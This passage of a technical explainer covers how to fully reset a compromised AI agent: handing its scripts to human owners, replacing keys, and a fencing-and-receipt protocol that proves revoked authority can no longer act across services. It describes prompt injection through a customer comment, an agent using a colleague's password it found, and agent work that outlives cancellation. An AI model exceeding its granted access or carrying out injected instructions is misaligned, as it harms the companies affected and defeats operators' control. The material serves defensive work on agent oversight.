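1. List everything the job depends on: the line in the cron table, the script it starts, the file that holds the key, and the page that shows the figures.
2. Decide what to keep. The manager needs only the daily totals, and a spreadsheet in a shared folder would do, so the engineer keeps the script and deletes the unfinished page.
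3. Name an owner who accepts. The finance manager agrees in writing to answer for the report and to say when it is no longer needed. The manager can't read code, so the engineer accepts responsibility for the script and its key.
4. Replace the credentials. The engineer creates a new key that can only read sales data and names it after the report. The script doesn't receive the key until the review is over.
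5. Review the code and the schedule. The engineer reads the script, checks where it sends data, and moves it to a company server. Cron would skip the job on any night when the laptop was asleep at two.
6. Record the transfer, including the date, the session that made the job, both people's names and what the review covered. The engineer also sets a date to ask whether the manager still reads the report.
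7. Remove the agent's identity, once nothing that the company is keeping depends on it.

Automatic transfers omit the third step. A manager who becomes responsible for a job through a staff workflow may not know that it exists, let alone what it should produce. If nobody accepts a resource, the company should stop it and then delete it after a waiting period.

The fourth step gives the script a separate key in the report's name. Using the finance manager's own login would be quicker, but the script could then do anything the manager can do, perhaps including issuing refunds, and it would stop working when the manager left. The separate key also lets the log show which requests came from the job. The protocol described next includes a formal version of this change of authority, for work that several people or agents share.

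An engineer can't always stop a service that customers are using while reviewing its code. After a routine reset, the engineer can create the new credential, switch the service to it and then revoke the old one. This is safe only if nothing the agent left behind can read the new credential. After a prompt injection, it is better to take the service offline until the review is complete.

If the company uses session tags to find resources to delete, the engineer should remove the tag from anything the company keeps. Otherwise, a later clean-up of the same session could delete the finance manager's report.

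Deleting the identity can reveal a dependency that the first step missed, so the engineer can disable the identity first and wait to see what breaks. Two nights are enough to test a nightly job, but a month-end invoice run requires waiting a month. In Entra, an owner can still restore a soft-deleted identity, so the company should delete it permanently once the wait is over.

Deleting an agent's identity may leave other records in Entra. The blueprint holds its own credentials, according to Rencore, and deleting one agent created from it doesn't remove them. Some agents also have a user account, for example to receive email. In a draft note since removed from its deletion guide, Microsoft asked its engineers to confirm whether deleting the identity also removes that account, so an administrator should search for the account separately.

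### Whether review and new credentials are enough

Handing a resource to a human owner deliberately preserves some of the agent's influence, which the reset is meant to end. If the agent's nightly script contains a mistake or a hidden instruction, it now runs with a valid key and a manager's approval. People may also be less likely to suspect it, because alerts on the agent's old credentials no longer cover it.

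New credentials reduce this danger, because a key that can only read sales can't issue a refund. But the script still needs to read the sales data, and the key doesn't control where the script sends it. The script could send each night's totals to the outside address in the customer's comment, and the payment firm would see only normal requests. A network rule that lets the script reach only the payment firm and the shared folder would block this.

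An engineer who reviews a short script will probably notice an outside address in it. Review is less reliable if the script downloads code or settings each time it runs, because these can change after the engineer has read them, so the engineer should replace such downloads with fixed copies. People also approve things they haven't fully understood, especially late in the day or when the agent sounds confident. Alexey Grigorev, an experienced engineer, still approved the command that deleted the DataTalks.Club platform.

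Someone looking for hidden instructions can also miss ordinary errors. Suppose the company sells 50 tickets at $40 on Tuesday and refunds five of them. The correct total is 45 × $40 = $1,800, but a script that ignores refunds reports $2,000. Nothing in the script looks suspicious, and $2,000 is a believable figure. Comparing a week of totals with the payment firm's statements would expose the mistake.

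If the script exports customer comments to the spreadsheet, the next instance of the agent may read the same malicious instruction when someone asks it to summarise the month's sales. The finance manager needs only the numbers, so the script should export nothing else.

For a job as small as the nightly report, rewriting the script is better than reviewing it. The engineer can write down what the report should contain and build a new script from that description, without copying the old one. A new instance of the agent could also do this, provided it can't see the old script or notes. The new script might contain a new mistake, so the week of comparisons is still necessary, but a hidden instruction in the old script would not carry over.

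A large service may be too expensive to rewrite, and a database's contents can't be rewritten. If the records came from another system, the company can load them again from there and compare the two sets. If records exist only in the agent's database, someone who knows what they should contain needs to check them, starting with those that affect payments or access. Review and new credentials reduce the risk but can't prove that the agent's work is sound.

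The company should keep a label on the resource showing that an agent made it, even after the resource changes owners. If the engineer later finds that another of the agent's scripts ignored refunds, they can use the label to find everything else that might contain the same mistake.

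## Proving that a reset is complete: the root-scoped quiescence protocol

The ticket company's engineer can confirm that the agent's run is cancelled, its token revoked and its process ended, and still miss an unread message at another company.

Zhu and Wang designed a protocol that combines such confirmations into a single proof. They call a source of authority, such as the engineer's original grant of access to the agent, a *root*. The protocol proves *root-scoped quiescence*, meaning that no listed service will accept another action under the root's old authority, and that every relevant action accepted before the cut-off has a receipt. Work under other people's authority can continue, and the protocol does not recall emails that were already sent.

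### A worker that serves two sources of authority

Zhu and Wang's counterexample is a remote worker that takes jobs under two roots, A and B. In the ticket company's case, suppose another firm runs a booking agent that buys blocks of seats from venues. Root A is the engineer's grant to the company's agent, and root B is the box-office manager's separate grant to the booking agent. Under root A, the company's agent reserves 40 seats at a venue and puts a message in the booking agent's queue telling it to buy them.

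The engineer now resets the company's agent and gets all three confirmations. An hour later, the booking agent reads the message and buys the seats. No system has malfunctioned. The cancellation applied to the agent's run, which had already sent the message. The venue had checked the agent's authority when it took the reservation, so it didn't ask for the token again. The process that exited was on the engineer's laptop, but the queue is at another firm.

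Shutting down the booking agent would prevent the purchase but also stop the manager's work. If the agent were left running, root A's authority would remain active in a worker that looks legitimate because of root B. The protocol therefore sorts work by the root that authorized it rather than by worker.

### Retiring the authority and fencing every service

Every root has an *epoch*, a version number that can only go up. Each job carries a record of the root and epoch that authorised it. If root A is at epoch 1, a reset has six steps:

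1. **Retire the old authority.** A central ledger moves root A to epoch 2. In the same transaction it freezes a list of every service that root A's work could reach, and a list of every message sent between services under epoch 1.
2. **Stop new grants.** From that moment the ledger refuses to issue, pass on or widen any authority under epoch 1. The next instance of the agent needs a new grant.
3. **Place a fence at every service.** Each service that can take a lasting action records the retirement in its own log and then refuses requests under epoch 1.
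4. **Account for each carrier.** Every job, timer, credential and reservation under epoch 1 must have ended, lost its power to act, finished its last action before the fence, or moved to other authority.
5. **Match the messages.** Every message on the frozen list needs a final receipt.
6. **Combine signed statements.** Each service signs a statement about its fence, carriers and messages. A separate verifier checks that the statements cover the whole list and refer to the same retirement.

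The ledger can't change every company's systems at the same instant, so a service may accept old work between the first step and the third. The protocol allows this if the service can show the order of events in its own log. Suppose entry 811 in the venue's log accepts a purchase under epoch 1, and entry 812 is the fence. The purchase stands, and the venue adds a receipt for it as entry 813. If another purchase request arrives under epoch 1 after that, the venue refuses it. For an accepted action *k*, a fence *b* and a receipt *r* in the same log, the rule is:

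*k* < *b* < *r*

The receipt has to come after the fence because the venue could accept more such actions until then. The protocol never compares the venue's log numbers with the ledger's, so the two companies don't need synchronised clocks.

Messages need a step of their own because two services can both truthfully report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them. Let *T* be the frozen list of messages, *S* the messages that services report sending, and *R* the messages with a final receipt. The verifier requires:

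*S* = *T* = *R*

Equal numbers of sent messages and receipts don't prove that every message has arrived. If services sent messages 1, 2 and 3 but the receipts are for 1, 2 and 9, the counts match even though message 3 may still be on its way.

A final receipt shows that the receiving service accepted the message into a named job, refused it at the fence, or let it expire at a deadline the service enforces. If the booking firm accepts the message about the 40 seats, the resulting job is added to the list of carriers, and the firm must account for it too.

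### Quiescent, not quiescent and indeterminate

The verifier can return three results.

| Result | What the evidence shows | In the booking example | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every service has its fence, and every carrier and message is accounted for | The booking firm refused the message at its fence, and no other old work remains | Rely on the old authority being unable to act again |
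| Not quiescent | Something under the old authority can still act, or an action lacks the required receipt | The message is still in the queue | End the work, move it to other authority, or investigate the action |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory | The booking firm hasn't replied | Get the evidence, or isolate the service |

If the verifier knows of a live job but is missing a statement from another service, the result is still "not quiescent", so that the missing statement doesn't hide the live job.

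A timeout never counts as success, because an hour of silence from the booking firm could equally mean that its queue is empty or that its queue is full and the connection is broken. But if the firm's system enforces an expiry by refusing any message older than an hour, and the firm can show that its clock is reliable, a message can no longer take effect once the hour has passed.

Because the protocol is this strict, one unreachable service can block the proof forever. Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol eventually finishes only if, among other conditions, every service recovers and every message gets a final receipt. A company may have good reasons to restart its agent before then, for instance after cutting off the unreachable service, but it would be doing so without proof that the reset is complete.

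An unresolved action is also a risk for the next instance. If the request to buy the 40 seats timed out, the new instance may find no tickets and buy 40 more. Many services can recognise a repeated request by its identifier. But Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent may react to a timeout by splitting the request or switching tools, and then the identifiers no longer match. They recommend treating the original purchase as possibly complete until the service confirms the outcome. The engineer should therefore give the new instance a list of pending purchases, or block it from buying seats for that concert.

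### Moving shared work to other authority

Some jobs can continue after root A is retired because another root could also have authorised them. For each job, the protocol records every minimal set of roots sufficient to authorise it, and which of these sets the job is using.

If either root is enough to authorize the job, the record is {A}, {B}. If the job needs both, for example because the company requires two approvals for large purchases, the record is {A, B}. Retiring root A leaves a job that needs both roots without enough authority, so it has to end.

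A job running under root A doesn't switch to root B automatically, even if it could use root B. It has to *rebind*, which means the system makes a fresh authorisation decision under root B's current epoch and replaces the old authority in a single step. The job's remaining operation must stay the same, and its permitted effects can't grow. Jobs it has already started don't inherit the change, so each needs its own receipt or has to be part of the same switch. Without these rules, someone could change the name on a job and keep using the authority that the engineer had withdrawn.

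This is a stricter version of giving the nightly sales report its own key and a human owner. Like a new key, a rebind doesn't show that the work is worth keeping. If the instruction hidden in a customer's comment had caused the order for 40 seats, a rebind would keep the order unchanged and attach the manager's valid authority to it. After a prompt injection, a person should review each job before it is rebound.

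### Which agents lose authority when a delegation ends

Sometimes an operator wants to withdraw one agent's permission to use another without retiring a whole root. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for this: revoke exactly the agents that lose every path of authority back to a root. Let *G* be the graph of all delegations, *W* the delegations that the operator withdraws, and reach(*G*) the set of agents that can be reached from a root by following delegations. The agents to revoke are:

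reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ *W*)

The backslash means "without". Suppose a company, as the root, delegates to a planning agent and a billing agent. Both delegate to a booking agent, which delegates to an email agent. The table compares VERA's rule with a common simpler method, which revokes the agent that received the withdrawn delegation and everything downstream of it.

| Withdrawn delegation | Agents that VERA revokes | Agents that the simpler method revokes |
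|---|---|---|
| Planning to booking | None | Booking, email |
| Company to planning | Planning | Planning, booking, email |
| Booking to email | Email | Email |
| Planning to booking and billing to booking, together | Booking, email | Booking, email |

When only the planning agent's delegation ends, the booking agent still has authority through billing, so the simpler method stops two agents that should keep working.

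The last row shows an error that software can make when it handles withdrawals one at a time. Each withdrawal alone leaves the booking agent with another path, so two separate calculations both return "none", but the correct answer for the pair is two agents. In the researchers' tests on random graphs, adding up separate answers missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of batches. A reset often withdraws many delegations at once, so the software should calculate their combined effect.

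A company that searches only its own records can make the opposite error. If the email agent belongs to another company and has no other source of authority, the search leaves it active.

The researchers also replayed withdrawals on workflows built with LangGraph, one of the frameworks in Khan's cancellation tests. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent still had authority through another path. VERA's rule kept the agent in all of them, while the simpler method always revoked it. A search limited to one company missed agents in all 880 cases where the correct answer spanned more than one company. These counts include 20 repeats of each workflow and input, and the researchers designed the workflows, so the results show that the rule works consistently but don't measure how often real companies share agents this way.

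The calculation took about two milliseconds for generated graphs of 2,000 agents, and checking the signatures on the proof took just under half a second. VERA treats any single path as enough authority, so a company that requires two approvals needs a different rule. It also relies on other systems to deliver revocations, and delivery can fail even after a receiver has acknowledged the notice.

VERA determines which agents may continue, but it doesn't cover work they have already accepted. The booking agent may keep its authority through billing while still holding a job that the planning agent gave it. Zhu and Wang's protocol would require that job to end or rebind.

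### Tests with and without fences

Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 cases. In the main comparison, a worker had already scheduled an action under the old authority. The test program sent a cancellation, and the worker acknowledged it but then attempted the action anyway.

| What the test program did besides cancelling | Runs | The worker's late action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | Accepted both times |
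| Retired the authority, without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Retired the authority and placed a fence | 2 | Refused both times |
| The same, then restarted the ledger | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a second process that had opened the ledger before the retirement | 1 | Refused |

The fence stopped the action. Retiring the authority was not enough, because the worker needed no new grant to carry it out. The second process had an outdated copy of the ledger that still listed epoch 1 as valid, but the design made the process reload the ledger before acting.

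Other cases tested the rules for evidence. The verifier returned "indeterminate" when it couldn't inspect a service or a fence was missing, and "not quiescent" when a job was open or a message was in transit. In another case, a job that required both roots was refused because it had only root B. All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified in advance, and a separately written checker confirmed every result.

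The researchers then altered the records in 44 ways, recalculating the digital fingerprints each time so that a simple tamper check would have passed. The checker rejected all 44 altered versions, including one in which a message appeared to have been sent after the retirement.

The suite used no live providers. The worker was a real process, but it only wrote harmless entries to a local file, and service types such as MCP appeared only as labels. The tests show that the implementation follows the design in cases that its designers chose. They don't show whether a payment firm or a cloud company could supply the required evidence, and the guarantee across several providers rests on the mathematical proof.

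### Late effects in real software

*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) fills part of this gap with test deployments of real software. The tests covered Kubernetes, NATS (which passes messages between programs) and Kafka (which stores streams of events). Santos-Grueiro paused a piece of work after it received permission, withdrew the permission or emptied the queue, waited for the system to indicate that this was done, and then let the work resume.

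| System | Sign that the old work was over | Old actions that still took effect | After a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | The permission was gone | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| NATS | The queue showed no stored or pending messages | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Kafka | Every server had applied the revocation | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The staged pauses made the failures almost certain, so the figures don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. They show that each system's usual sign of completion can come too early. The Kubernetes repair checks permission a second time just before saving. The NATS repair waits for work that the queue has already handed out, and the Kafka repair delays the success reply until earlier requests have finished. None of the repairs blocked legitimate work in the designated trials.

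Santos-Grueiro's first model of Kafka ended when every server had applied the revocation, but a request that had already passed the permission check could still write its data. A proof based on that model would have been correct but would have missed the write. Each fence in Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore has to be at the last point where the service can still refuse the action.

### A complete list and cooperating services

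Zhu and Wang's guarantee depends on the frozen list naming every service that the old authority could reach. The verifier detects when a listed service sends no statement, but it cannot detect a service missing from the list, so it can return "quiescent" while that service carries out an old job.

Retiring the engineer's grant does not affect the colleague's database password that the agent found, so the engineer has to treat the colleague's access as another root. The protocol covers the API key that the agent created only if the payment firm recorded that the key came from the agent's token. The engineer therefore still needs the audit logs to build the list that the proof depends on.

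The protocol also requires each service to attach the root and epoch to every job, check them at the last moment, keep a log that survives a crash, and sign a truthful statement. A valid signature proves who made the statement, but the engineer still has to trust that the service checked everywhere it needed to.

A service may have the necessary control but not offer it to agents. GitHub's own interface can refuse to merge a code change if the code has changed since someone reviewed it, but the agent tool that Santos-Grueiro tested cannot request this check. In an audit of 20 operations, Santos-Grueiro found that the agent tools preserved a relevant control in 11, omitted it in two, weakened it in two and moved it to a different decision point in five. An engineer setting up fences should therefore use each service's own interface where possible.

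Zhou and Zhang list recovery across services with different abilities as an open problem. They suggest basing the recovery plan on whether each service can cancel work, recognise duplicates and report outcomes.

### Cancellation in MCP and A2A

Two open standards show how few guarantees current services have to make. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. Its Tasks extension is for slow jobs such as preparing a report or converting a video, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different makers give one another tasks. The table draws on Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* and A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

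| | MCP Tasks | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| What a server must do with a valid cancellation | Acknowledge it; the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work" | Attempt to cancel, and return the task's updated state |
| What may happen instead | The task keeps working, or finishes normally | The task has already ended, or can't be cancelled at its current stage |
| What happens to the record | The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the request | The server may delete a cancelled task and answer a repeated request with "not found" |

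Even a "canceled" status may only acknowledge the request. Agno's A2A server documentation, *Cancel Agent Task*, warns that this status doesn't prove an active worker has stopped. Model Context Protocol's C# library passes a cancellation signal to the tool, which must then act on it, much like the JavaScript tools in Khan's tests.

These loose promises are reasonable for everyday use. The server may already have sent the email or charged the card by the time a cancellation arrives, so a guarantee to stop everything would sometimes be false. Zhu and Wang accept the standards' design and combine a cancellation reply, as one piece of evidence, with a fence and a final receipt.

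An operator can learn more through both MCP and A2A by keeping each task's identifier and checking the task's status until it reaches a final state. MCP allows the operator's software to discard the identifier immediately, which would make that check impossible. In A2A, "not found" can mean either that the task doesn't exist or that the account used for the check can't see it. An engineer who checks from a new account could get this response while the task is still running, so the check needs an account that could already see the task.

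### A service that reveals too little

A2A lists "opaque execution" among its design principles, meaning agents can work together without revealing their internal plans and tools. This protects trade secrets and lets companies connect very different systems, but it also creates a problem that no verifier can solve.

Zhu and Wang prove this by comparing two situations. In one, the booking firm has no old work left. In the other, it holds one delayed job that can still buy the seats. The firm offers no complete list of its jobs and no fence that would stop the purchase, so the engineer can't tell the two situations apart, and any verifier must return the same result for both. Since "quiescent" would be wrong in the second situation, the only safe result is "indeterminate", even though this means the verifier can't certify the first, where the reset is complete.

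More analysis of the same observations can't help, so the engineer needs the firm to provide a complete list of its jobs, a fence, an expiry that its systems enforce, or a final receipt for the work. A fence further along may also be enough to rule out some actions. If every seat purchase has to go through the venue, and the venue refuses requests under epoch 1, a hidden job at the booking firm can't buy the seats. It could still email customers or order from a venue with no fence. The engineer can mark the seat purchase as closed, but has to keep the booking firm's other possible actions as "unknown" in the inventory.
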